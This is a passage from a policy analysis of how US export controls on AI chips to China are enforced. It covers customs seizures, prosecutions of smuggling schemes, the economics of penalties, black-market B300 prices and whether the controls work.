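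Ownership records can partly substitute for knowing the people behind a company. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, so that a listed company could not buy through a subsidiary. In November BIS suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, and it may extend the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The rule would help against ordinary corporate groups, whose shareholdings are on record, but would do little against a front company registered in the name of a smuggler's relative.

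### Seizures on partial information

Customs officers have stopped AI servers without knowing who was going to use them. On 15 October 2026, officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport intercepted 30 servers worth about $12.1 million that the shipper had declared as electric components, according to Popular AI's *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (2026). Under US pressure, Malaysia has since 2025 required a permit to send US-origin AI chips onward, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

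The permit rule reduces what customs needs to know. Officers could hold the servers because of a false declaration and a missing permit, whereas without the rule they might have had to show that the servers were going to China. Malaysian officials have not said who made the chips, where the servers came from or where they were going, except that both places are in Asia. They linked the shipment to a syndicate that moves chips through the country, according to Evertiq's *Malaysia seizes AI servers in suspected chip smuggling network* (2026), so they may have had a tip.

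If each server held eight chips, the officers stopped 240 chips, less than 0.1 per cent of the 280,000 in Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025.

The Taiwanese case involved a larger interception. Prosecutors in the port city of Keelung allege a plan to send 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to China (Stan, 2026, *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*). Several of the accused were senior managers at Taiwanese companies or the local branches of international ones (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China*).

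The group allegedly sent 64 of the servers through Japan. Authorities intercepted 56 of those because of problems with the documents, and the other eight got through, according to *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China* (Morales, 2026). Since 74 of the 130 servers allegedly reached China, all 66 that were not sent through Japan must also have got through.

Authorities stopped 43 per cent of the servers in this case, but the usual share is probably much lower. An interception gives investigators a reason to look for the rest of the scheme, so schemes in which nothing is intercepted are less likely to become cases.

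Officers in Malaysia and in the Taiwanese case had a reason to act because the paperwork was bad, but they have very little to act on when it looks in order. In the ALX case, the shipments leaving the United States had documents for Malaysia or Singapore that looked valid, and exports to those countries didn't need a licence at the time, EconoTimes reports. In Operation Gatekeeper, workers at a US warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN, and the smugglers declared the chips as adapters. To detect them, an officer would have had to open the right box and recognise the chips.

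ALX also failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore. A failed check can give BIS a reason to stop a company's next shipment, but it comes too late to stop the one that officials went to look for.

Harithas suggests ways to get information about smuggling routes sooner. Only certified distributors would sell the chips, and only preapproved logistics companies would carry them, using digital shipping documents that are harder to forge. The carriers would have to tell BIS when a consignment did not arrive on time. This would probably catch goods that disappear on the way to a declared buyer, but it would not have caught the main scheme alleged in the Supermicro case, in which the servers did reach the declared buyer and then left for China in unmarked boxes.

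### Restricting whole countries

BIS needs less information about individual buyers if it requires a licence for chip exports to a whole country, as it did for five countries in November 2026. To choose the countries, it needed only a rough idea of where diversion happens. Applicants must then supply the names, addresses and intended uses that BIS would otherwise have to find itself.

The licensing rule would have covered the biggest known cases, since Megaspeed and, reportedly, the front company in the Supermicro case were in countries on the list. The ALX shipments would also have needed licences, and an officer at a US port could have stopped them for not having one. But smugglers who declare their chips as adapters won't apply for a licence, and those who do apply can lie. A licensing officer might have believed the front company's allegedly false leases, but would at least have had time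 to check them before the servers left.

A country-wide licensing rule would mostly burden honest buyers. In the first invented example, suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 orders come from the five countries, including 200 of the 300 bound for China. The rule would make 1,800 honest buyers apply for licences so that officials could examine 200 smugglers. Only 10 per cent of applicants would be smugglers, compared with 33 per cent of the customers that the cruder check flagged. The rule would also not cover the 100 smuggled orders from other countries.

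The rule's exemption for US-headquartered buyers reduces this burden, but unevenly. An American cloud company can keep building in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian or Japanese competitor has to wait for one. The exemption also gives smugglers a reason to set up fronts that look American. That may not be very difficult, since ALX and Janford were both registered in the United States.

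Allies have objected to broad licensing before. According to Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration dropped the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and US partners. BIS said at the time that the rule could hold back American innovation and complicate diplomacy. A rule that lists five countries offends fewer governments. Singapore first responded that it was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

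The United States also needs these governments' help, because their customs officers are the ones who can open the crates. In the November rule, BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status in the export control system. Pressure seems to have worked on Malaysia, which introduced its permit rule and then used it. But BIS still put Malaysia on the list less than three weeks after the country announced its seizure on 28 October. Other governments may conclude that catching smugglers won't protect them from restrictions.

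Smugglers can also move their routes to countries that are not on the list, such as Japan, which was allegedly part of both the Taiwanese scheme and the plan to supply Megaspeed after Supermicro had blocked it. The commerce secretary can add more countries, but a licence requirement for Japan would affect a close ally with a large legitimate demand for chips. BIS would also have to notice the new route first, and by then some chips would already be in China.

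## What does it take to punish a smuggler?

When chips get through, the government can still pursue the people who sent them. It has years to build a case, while a customs officer may have an afternoon to check a shipment, but it needs evidence that will hold up in court.

### What a case has to prove

Most criminal cases over AI chips use ECRA or the general law against smuggling goods out of the United States. Under ECRA, prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that an item needed a licence and had none, and that the defendant wilfully exported it or helped someone else to. In a civil case, BIS doesn't have to prove wilfulness and only has to show that the other elements are more likely true than not. Civil and criminal investigations often run side by side, according to Morrison Foerster, and can start from a detained shipment, an end-use check or a whistleblower's report.

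Investigators can easily establish whether a chip needed a licence and had one, because the requirement depends on the chip's specifications and BIS knows which licences it has granted. It is much harder to show who was behind an order and what they knew. The paperwork names the front company, so investigators need bank records or messages to find the person who paid. Lies help show that someone knew a sale was illegal, since a person who thought it was legal would have little reason to invent a customer.

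Prosecutors often don't need to prove that the chips arrived in China. Attempt and conspiracy are also crimes, so a case can succeed even if no chips left the warehouse. Proof of arrival matters more when a defendant sold chips to a company in, say, Malaysia and claims to have believed they would stay there. It also affects how large the offence looks at sentencing.

Grunewald and Fist say enforcement lacks "detailed data", including serial numbers, but the evidence the Justice Department has described in its chip cases is mostly messages, payments and false paperwork. This may just reflect which cases the department can bring. Many of the defendants were in the United States, where agents can seize phones and demand bank records. If a broker in Kuala Lumpur deletes his messages, a serial number read in a Chinese data centre might be the only lead.

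### Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, was the first person convicted of diverting AI chips, according to the prosecutor quoted by the Texas public broadcaster KEDT (2025). He and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, three years after the controls began. The Justice Department kept the pleas sealed until December, when it announced them in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

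The Wire China, a business magazine, reconstructed the scheme from court papers. Hsu bought the chips from Lenovo and told its compliance staff that they were for a US customer. His first order was for 60 circuit boards, each holding up to eight H100s, at $10.8 million. A courier company collected the boards in North Carolina in November 2024 and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. The buyer was a Shenzhen company not named in the court papers. Nothing in the papers suggests that Lenovo was involved in the smuggling, and Lenovo says Hsu falsified his identity and paperwork.

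The second order was for 300 boards, at a total price of $55.6 million. This time Hsu told Lenovo that the user was an AI company in Thailand. The court papers identify the buyer as Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. In February 2025 BIS agents detained the first 32 boards in Atlanta. Hsu then switched to a network of warehouses around New York, where workers relabelled the chips.

In early May someone told investigators about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. BIS sent an undercover agent and quietly removed the chips, and the smugglers thought thieves had taken them. A person connected with Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million for their return, but wanted a team to inspect them first. Investigators watched the inspection on surveillance cameras, and an associate of the smugglers then wired the money to a government-controlled account. When the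 smugglers arrived with three lorries to collect the chips, BIS detained the chips again.

This gave prosecutors the goods, a payment, a group chat and film of the people involved. They could get all of it because the chips were still in the United States. If the same pallets had been in a warehouse in Johor, BIS could not have taken them away or run the operation without the Malaysian government's help.

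Hsu kept the scheme going for about three months after a shipment was detained in Atlanta. The investigators' next breakthrough came from a tip. Grunewald told The Wire China that someone had reported the scheme "out of the goodness of their heart".

Hsu had agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips from this case, about a quarter of that number, as having reached China, so the $160 million in the announcement is a poor measure of how much got there. The United States seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

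Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia IT company, and Fanyue "Tom" Gong. Yuan allegedly organised the inspection team, and Gong allegedly ran the relabelling. Both have pleaded not guilty. Yuan faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine under ECRA, and Gong faces up to 10 years for conspiring to smuggle. The court papers describe other participants, including a second supplier in Massachusetts and a group chat with 20 to 30 members, but by early 2026 prosecutors had charged only three people and Hao Global.

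Hsu faced up to ten years at a hearing set for 18 February 2026. Covering Katy News, a local outlet, reported that he had agreed to cooperate and could get a shorter sentence. Such cooperation is one way prosecutors can reach people who don't appear on any paperwork.

### An order for 750 servers

In the next large case, no chips were shipped. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an order that Tommy Shad English of Atlanta placed with a California server maker in October 2023. The order was for 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips, at a total price of about $170 million. English allegedly placed it in the name of a company in Thailand and signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China.

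English paid more than $20 million in January 2024. As a compliance review approached, he asked the server maker to copy in his two alleged partners, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly. The server maker pointed out that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" to have nobody from the Thai company on the email. The chip manufacturer then tried and failed to verify the Thai user, and the sale fell through. In April, English allegedly tried again with a second Thai company and 500 servers, but that deal also failed.

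The evidence that Kelly and Zheng knew about the ban is unusually good. In March 2024 Kelly allegedly drafted a message to potential partners saying he had customers in China but that it was "a banned country". Zheng told him to remove every reference to China. When Kelly replied that he had already told other people, Zheng wrote that "no one can hold it as evidence" because they were only talking. If the messages are genuine, Zheng was wrong, because an agreement to break the export rules is most of what prosecutors need to prove a conspiracy.

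Prosecutors filed complaints on 20 March 2026, 29 months after the first order and 23 months after the second. The Justice Department does not say how investigators learned of the scheme. Gerut (2026) reported in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that the government then had until June to decide on formal charges.

The case shows that company checks can work, but also that careless smugglers are the easiest to prosecute. These three allegedly put their plans in writing and drew attention to the Chinese partner themselves. More careful smugglers would have left less evidence and might have obtained the servers.

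### Three other prosecutions

In August 2025 prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals over ALX Solutions, the Californian company that BIS had caught through an end-use check in Singapore. According to the Justice Department, ALX sent at least 21 shipments to shipping and freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia but received no payment from them. It was paid instead by companies in Hong Kong and China, including one that sent $1 million in January 2024. Investigators could find this mismatch in US records without tracing any chips abroad.

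The Tampa case concerns Janford Realtor, the supposed estate agency. The Justice Department (2025) announced the arrests of four people in November 2025. Gerut reports that, according to prosecutors, 400 A100s went to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and law enforcement stopped two further attempts to send 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s. *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (Axelbank, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that a Tampa man who had used the fake office had pleaded guilty to export violations.

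The largest of these cases is also the newest. Agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer Servers* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he smuggled the servers using false paperwork and shipments through third countries, and an FBI official said he had sold the technology to the Chinese government. The alleged shipments date from 2023 and 2024, according to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million worth of computer servers* (2026).

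| Case | Alleged quantity | How investigators got onto it | Time to charge or arrest | Status in the latest reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global and Gatekeeper | $160 million; over 7,000 chips ordered | Detained shipment, tip, undercover agent | Hsu arrested in the month the scheme ended | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; two others pleaded not guilty |
| 750 servers | $170 million; nothing shipped | Not disclosed; company checks had stopped the order | 23 months after the second order | Three people charged |
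| ALX Solutions | At least 21 shipments | Failed end-use check; export and payment records | Within weeks of the last alleged conduct, but nearly three years after the first | Two charged; one probably sentenced |
| Tampa | 400 A100s shipped; other chips stopped | Two attempts stopped by law enforcement | About ten months after the last A100 shipments | At least one guilty plea |
| Lui | Over $300 million | FBI investigation | At least 21 months | Arrested |

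Cases take longer when agents have to reconstruct a scheme than when they catch it in progress. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer, told Gerut that most investigations take years and that current ones may not lead to charges for several more. By then the users have already got much of the benefit of the chips. If Lui's servers did reach China in 2023, their users had them for almost three years before his arrest.

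### Fines on companies within reach

BIS's largest recent penalties did not involve AI chips. In July 2025 Cadence, a US company that makes software for designing chips, settled civil and criminal cases over technology it had supplied to a Chinese university on the Entity List. The US government believes the university uses American technology to build supercomputers for simulating nuclear explosions. Morrison Foerster describes the settlement without naming the company, and gives the terms as a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures. According to Gerut, Cadence pleaded guilty and admitted that its employees had transferred the technology.

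In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million for illegally sending $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. The fine was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows.

Gerut counts nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China in the 12 months to May 2026. Cadence and Applied Materials account for about $392 million (93 per cent) of that. Both are large, wealthy US companies that need BIS's goodwill for future licences, so BIS did not have to identify or locate them, or chase them for payment.

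Grunewald and Fist argue that BIS is strong against companies like these but weak abroad. The Applied Materials equipment went through South Korea, and Cadence's customer was in China, so BIS can punish an offence committed abroad as long as the offender has something to lose in the United States. BIS can sometimes punish foreign companies too. Exyte, a European company, paid $1.5 million for a transfer that its Chinese subsidiary made within China.

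Huawei is a harder test because it is Chinese and had strong reason to fight the charges. In November 2026 a Brooklyn jury convicted it and three affiliates on ten of 12 counts, including bank fraud, sanctions violations and conspiracy to steal trade secrets, as Frank (2026) reports in *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*. Huawei plans to appeal. US prosecutors can therefore bring a big Chinese company to trial, but this case, which had already drawn international attention in 2018, took eight years and a trial of more than two months.

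A front company in Malaysia has no US headquarters, no licences to protect and perhaps very little money. Local prosecutors can sometimes do better than BIS, as the charges in Singapore and Taiwan suggest, but they apply their own laws and choose their own priorities. Apart from such prosecutions, the CNAS point holds fairly well for the companies that matter most in chip smuggling.

Server makers are the obvious companies in the AI chip trade that BIS can reach. But to fine one, BIS would have to show that the server maker itself broke the rules, and the customer alone may have been responsible for the illegal shipment.

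### When does smuggling stop paying?

A smuggler who bought chips for $50 million and resold them in China for $103 million would make $53 million before other costs. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction, or $206 million if the resale price counts as the value.

If p is the chance of punishment, and a punished smuggler loses the profit as well as paying the fine, smuggling breaks even when:

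(1 − p) × 53 = p × 206

This gives p = 53 / 259, or about 20 per cent. Above that chance of punishment, the smuggler loses money on average. The answer changes a lot with what the government actually manages to take:

| What a punished smuggler loses | Chance of punishment needed to make smuggling unprofitable |
|---|---|
| The profit, plus twice the resale price ($206 million) | 20% |
| The profit, plus twice the profit ($106 million) | 33% |
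| The profit, plus twice the purchase price ($100 million) | 35% |
| The chips, seized before resale, but no fine | 51% |
| The profit, plus $10 million, which is all the company has | 84% |
| Nothing, because the government can't collect | No chance is high enough |

A fine of twice the profit is similar to the maximum Hao Global faced in its criminal case, which was twice its gross gain. With such a fine, the break-even chance is a third, whatever the size of the deal. Seizing the chips is more useful than it may seem, because it doesn't require a verdict against a foreign company and the smuggler has already paid for them.

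The current chance of punishment is unknown, but it must be lower than the chance of being discovered. Epoch AI assumed that about 25 per cent of smuggled computing power had been discovered, including cases known only from the press. If half of all discovered smuggling led to the full $206 million penalty, the chance of punishment would be 12.5 per cent, and smugglers would still make an average of about $21 million per sale.

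Missing data can also reduce the penalty itself. In the Supermicro case, the shipments that prosecutors specifically say reached China were worth about a fifth of what the front company bought. Suppose the government can prove only a fifth of the sales in the example. The smuggler then forfeits $10.6 million of profit and pays a $41.2 million fine, but keeps the other $42.4 million of profit. That leaves the smuggler $1.2 million ahead even if punishment is certain, so the government would need records of more of the sales, not a higher detection rate, to change the result.

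### Prison

The example leaves out legal fees, lost customers and, above all, prison. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) notes that the Justice Department treats wilful export violations as serious national security crimes, which is consistent with ECRA's maximum prison sentence of 20 years.

Actual sentences can be far shorter. On 12 June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The defendant was probably one of those in the ALX case, because the same US attorney's office had charged them ten months earlier. The extra day usually helps the prisoner, since federal inmates can earn time off for good behaviour only on terms longer than a year.

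In an older case, Yi-Chi Shih, an electrical engineer in Los Angeles, got a harsher sentence of 63 months in prison and a $300,000 fine over chips with military uses that went to China, according to the Justice Department. The two sentences aren't directly comparable, because a jury had convicted Shih after a seven-week trial, on mail fraud and other counts as well as export violations.

Prison probably deters helpers more than organisers. A warehouse worker who is offered $20,000 to relabel boxes, and who faces a 10 per cent chance of a year in prison, should refuse if avoiding that year is worth more than $200,000 to him. An organiser who would make $53 million at the same risk should refuse only if avoiding the year is worth more than $530 million. Organisers need people to receive, repack and store the goods, so deterring helpers could raise the cost of smuggling even if the organisers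 are willing to take the risk.

None of this affects an organiser who stays in China, as two of the four people charged in the Supermicro case show. But to avoid arrest, an organiser has to give up travelling abroad, possibly for years. Zheng, who lives in Hong Kong, appeared before a judge in California three days after prosecutors filed the complaint against him.

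## Can anyone tell whether the controls work?

Prosecutors could convict many more smugglers without anyone knowing whether the export controls work. "Work" can mean several things, and each would take different measurements:

| Question | What someone would have to measure |
|---|---|
| Do the controls reduce the chips China gets? | All the computing power China obtains, legally or not, and how much it would have bought without the controls |
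| Does enforcement reduce smuggling? | How the smuggled amount changes after officials act, with other causes ruled out |
| Do fewer chips slow Chinese AI? | What Chinese developers build with the chips they have, and what they would have built with more |

Every row includes a comparison with something that did not happen, so better records could narrow these questions but not settle them. The answers can also differ from row to row. Smuggling could double while China still got far fewer chips than it wanted, or smuggling could stop while Chinese developers kept up by writing more efficient software.

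### Smuggled chips as a share of China's computing power

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent. For inference (running finished models), they estimate between 1 and 30 per cent, with a median of 6 per cent.

The two medians differ mainly because of the H20, which Nvidia could still sell to China that year. Chips rarely reach their theoretical speed, and Grunewald and Fist assume that an H20 gets closer to it than an H100 does, especially in inference. They use 60 per cent against 40 in training, and 80 per cent against 12 in inference. Since an H20 has about 0.15 of an H100's theoretical speed, this gives:

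- Training: 0.15 × 60 / 40 = 0.225 of an H100
- Inference: 0.15 × 80 / 12 = 1 H100

Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20s in 2024. They are equivalent to 225,000 H100s for training but a million H100s for inference, so the smuggled chips look smaller compared with the inference total.

Huawei's chips are harder to count. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that TSMC made 2 to 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) for Huawei. Each Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip, uses two dies, and about a quarter of the chips fail in packaging, which leaves 750,000 to 1.125 million working chips. The gap between these figures is more than twice the 140,000 chips in their median estimate for smuggling. It is also unclear in which year Huawei used the dies. If it kept many of them for 2025, smuggled chips were a larger share of what China acquired in 2024.

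Huawei got these dies despite US controls by ordering them through an intermediary, but none of the smuggling estimates includes them. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that DeepSeek's researchers put the 910C at 60 per cent of an H100's performance. By that measure, even 750,000 910Cs would equal 450,000 H100s, over four times the CNAS median for smuggled computing power in 2024. Huawei's orders from a chip factory may therefore have been the biggest breach of the controls in that period.

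For everything through 2025, Epoch AI puts the smuggled share at roughly a third, and at more than half if the top of its range is right. It equates the 300,000 or so H100e in reported cases to a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million H100e from those sources. This table shows how the share changes if that figure is wrong:

| Smuggled through 2025 | Other sources 0.9 million H100e | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
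|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 H100e | 24% | 19% | 14% |
| 660,000 | 42% | 35% | 27% |
| 1.6 million | 64% | 57% | 47% |

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 vary by a factor of two. According to McGuire, the Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. If each chip has 60 per cent of an H100's performance, which is DeepSeek's figure, the difference between 200,000 and 400,000 chips is about 120,000 H100e. That matters, but the uncertainty about smuggling is ten times as large.

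Counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would make smuggled chips a smaller part of what those companies actually use.

### What China would have bought

We can't tell from the share alone how many chips the controls kept out, although a third sounds like a serious failure. We would also have to guess how many chips China would have bought without the controls.

Before the controls, China provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, according to McGuire. Jensen Huang said Nvidia would make 4 to 5 million AI chips in 2025, and about 80 per cent of them were reportedly Blackwells. If a Blackwell is worth 2.5 H100s, a fifth of that output would have been about 900,000 chips, or 2 million H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 is 480,000 H100e, and its upper limit is 1.3 million.

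China might not have kept its old share without the controls, because American cloud companies now spend seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones do. McGuire thinks the Chinese companies spend less mainly because they can't get the chips. If China would have bought only a tenth of Nvidia's output, that would be 1 million H100e, less than Epoch AI's upper limit of 1.3 million, and the controls would seem to have kept nothing out. But the two figures are hard to reconcile, because buyers who took 1.3 million at black-market prices would presumably have taken at least as many at the normal price.

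So the controls have very probably reduced the number of Nvidia chips that China gets. The size of the reduction is much less clear.

### Why counting cases misleads

The number of smuggling cases depends both on how much smuggling there is and on how much of it investigators find. Suppose they uncover 10 schemes one year and 20 the next, after finding a tenth of all schemes in the first year. The 20 cases could mean any of these:

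- 200 schemes, 10 per cent found: smuggling has doubled
- 100 schemes, 20 per cent found: smuggling has not changed
- 50 schemes, 40 per cent found: smuggling has halved

A drop in cases is just as ambiguous, since smugglers may have given up or become more careful.

Prosecutions can also come years after the alleged smuggling. Greg Lui was arrested in October 2026 over servers allegedly shipped in 2023 and 2024, so the number of prosecutions in a given year is weak evidence of how much smuggling took place that year.

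Even a real rise in smuggling doesn't prove that enforcement got worse. Epoch AI attributes part of the 2025 increase to a rule change, the restriction on the H20. BIS could have caught the same proportion of shipments as before while more chips got through.

### What black-market prices show

Prices are useful evidence because they don't depend on investigators finding anything. If enforcement makes chips harder to smuggle, they should cost more in China than in the United States. Comparing the two prices removes the effect of changes in world demand, which would affect both.

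Reports conflict on the size of the premium in 2024. Grunewald and Fist found hardly any, and they cite a Financial Times report that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. But Epoch AI thinks resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times what server makers charge. Two of the orders on its list had markups of 28 and 106 per cent. Some of the disagreement may come from comparing against different prices, since a small American buyer would also pay more than a server maker charges its large customers.

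In 2026 the premium became too large for such differences to explain. The best series is for servers with eight B300s, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It comes from 华尔街见闻's *倒卖B300* ("Reselling B300s"), an article by the Chinese business magazine Caijing; a June report on the Chinese news site ifeng, 凤凰网's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026); and Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. Caijing gives the US factory price as about $550,000, which this table uses throughout:

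| Date in 2026 | Asking price in China | Multiple of $550,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 5.5 to 7 million yuan ($0.8 to $1.0 million) | 1.5 to 1.9 | 华尔街见闻 |
| June | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | 2.0 | 凤凰网 |
| 10 October | Over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | 4.6 | 华尔街见闻 |
| November | Up to $3.4 million | 6.2 | Ferreira |

The June report used a US price of $400,000, which would make that month's multiple 2.8. Ferreira puts the November markup at five to six times. Whichever US price is right, the multiple roughly tripled between April and October.

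Older chips also rose in price. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that servers with five-year-old A100s had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, and that buyers were adapting gaming cards for AI work. Buyers would not do that if they could easily get B300s, so the shortage seems real.

The cause of the price rise is harder to identify. James links it to a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze, and ifeng's report attributes it to US pressure on the grey market. But Beijing was also restricting imports of Nvidia chips, and Chinese demand for computing power was growing. Higher demand and lower supply both raise prices. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether smugglers were selling more chips or fewer, and we don't have that figure.

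These are also asking prices, and many of the sellers have nothing to sell. Caijing followed a broker who flew to Shenzhen to find B300s. One night he joined 40 or 50 people outside a hotel where a server owner was supposed to be staying, and everyone he asked was another broker. One seller claimed to have a server but would sell it only if the buyer also signed up for eight more to be delivered later. Some of the buyers were fake too, and one sent a forged bank statement. After nearly two months, the broker had not made a deal.

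Other market signals have similar problems:

- **Number of sellers.** Caijing found that restaurant owners, gold dealers, bitcoin miners and beauty salon owners had all become B300 brokers. High prices attracted them, so the number of sellers can go up while the number of chips goes down. This is also a reason to be careful with the CNAS estimate, which rests on a count of sellers.
- **Delivery times.** A longer wait than the few weeks of 2024 could mean fewer chips or more customers, as with prices.
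- **Size of orders.** In 2024 a broker could arrange an order for 2,400 chips, and in 2026 Caijing's broker haggled over a single server. That fits a shortage, but big buyers have no need to stand outside a hotel in Shenzhen.

A stricter rule can put more chips on the market. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s went up for sale in late November, and that a dealer called GPU Mart attributed the surge to the new US rule on remote access. Owners who had been renting chips to Chinese customers probably chose to sell them rather than apply for a licence. Anyone counting listings that week would have seen a boom in the trade. A Shenzhen vendor also said he sold to Russians and Iranians, so not every chip on sale in China stays there.

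The prices are still the best evidence that smuggling became harder in 2026. They fit poorly with the idea that Chinese companies can get whatever chips they want, which was easier to believe in 2024. But high prices also raise profits for the smugglers who remain. Someone who buys a server for $550,000 and sells it in Shenzhen for $2.5 million makes nearly $2 million before other expenses.

### Whether fewer chips slow Chinese AI

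In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to the best American ones of a few months earlier. Many commentators took R1 as proof that the controls had failed. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) agrees that R1 partly reflected a failure of the first controls, but argues that large numbers of advanced chips are still necessary.

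DeepSeek says it trained V3, its main model at the time, on H800 chips. Nvidia could legally sell those to China until October 2023, and Grunewald and Fist estimate that they performed only 10 to 30 per cent worse than the versions sold elsewhere. V3 is therefore weak evidence about the stricter controls that followed.

Which chips DeepSeek had is also uncertain. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, reported that it had at least 10,000 H100s, which were never legal in China. DeepSeek would have good reason to hide them. But much of its engineering was designed to cope with slow links between chips, the H800's main weakness, so it probably did use many H800s.

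DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on chips, not money. According to McGuire, the company still called computing power its biggest constraint in December 2025. A company that wants the controls lifted has reason to say this, but it also has reason not to tell customers about its weaknesses.

The gap between Chinese and American models can't show whether the controls work, because software improves as well as hardware. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms alone bring a threefold gain each year. If Chinese developers stay close to American ones, they may not need more chips, or they may be using better software to make up for a shortage. A shortage can also mean that developers run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers, which a comparison of the best models wouldn't reveal.

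For training a single model, who has the smuggled chips matters more than how many there are. Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which 10,000 chips could do in 12 days. Those chips would make up under 2 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggled computing power. But McGuire says the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year. After two years of growth at that rate, a training run would take the same 10,000 chips nearly seven months. A developer would then need a much larger cluster, which is harder to put together from smuggled parts.

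### What Congress and the public can see

Outsiders can't accurately count even legal sales, because ECRA generally keeps licence applications confidential. But the Commerce Department must give "any information obtained at any time" under the export rules to the chairman or senior minority member of a congressional committee responsible for the subject.

On 23 July 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used a statutory power to demand documents from Kessler about a possible loophole for chip factories, according to the committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). Warren argued that BIS's due diligence rule for factories such as TSMC depended on the worldwide licensing in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration was not enforcing. In her view, Huawei could again get chips made through an intermediary. Whether it can would also affect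 the smuggled share, since it affects how many chips Huawei has.

On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licence information. In *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the committee calls this the most detailed public disclosure in ECRA's history. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

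The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) quotes McGuire as astonished that over 30 per cent of the chips "sent to China" went to companies the Pentagon considers military. These four companies account for 31 per cent of the chips approved, but several large Chinese internet companies reportedly received only about 10,000 H200s each. Inquisitr reports that some of the approved buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had cleared their licences.

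The committee also alleges that Nvidia asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with its sales to Chinese companies. Nvidia says its approvals came with strict conditions. If the committee is right, BIS's licence files contain leads on smugglers as well as figures for legal sales.

Neither member of Congress could get information that BIS never had, such as the details of sales that didn't need a licence.

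### The same leak, two policies

Evidence that chips get through can be used to argue against the controls or for better enforcement. Opponents can argue that China gets the chips anyway, so the United States is only giving up sales and helping Huawei. McGuire writes that the administration allowed H200 sales partly because it was worried about Huawei. Grunewald and Fist conclude from the same evidence that BIS needs more money and better information. They think the controls are not working as intended but still "significantly constrain Chinese companies".

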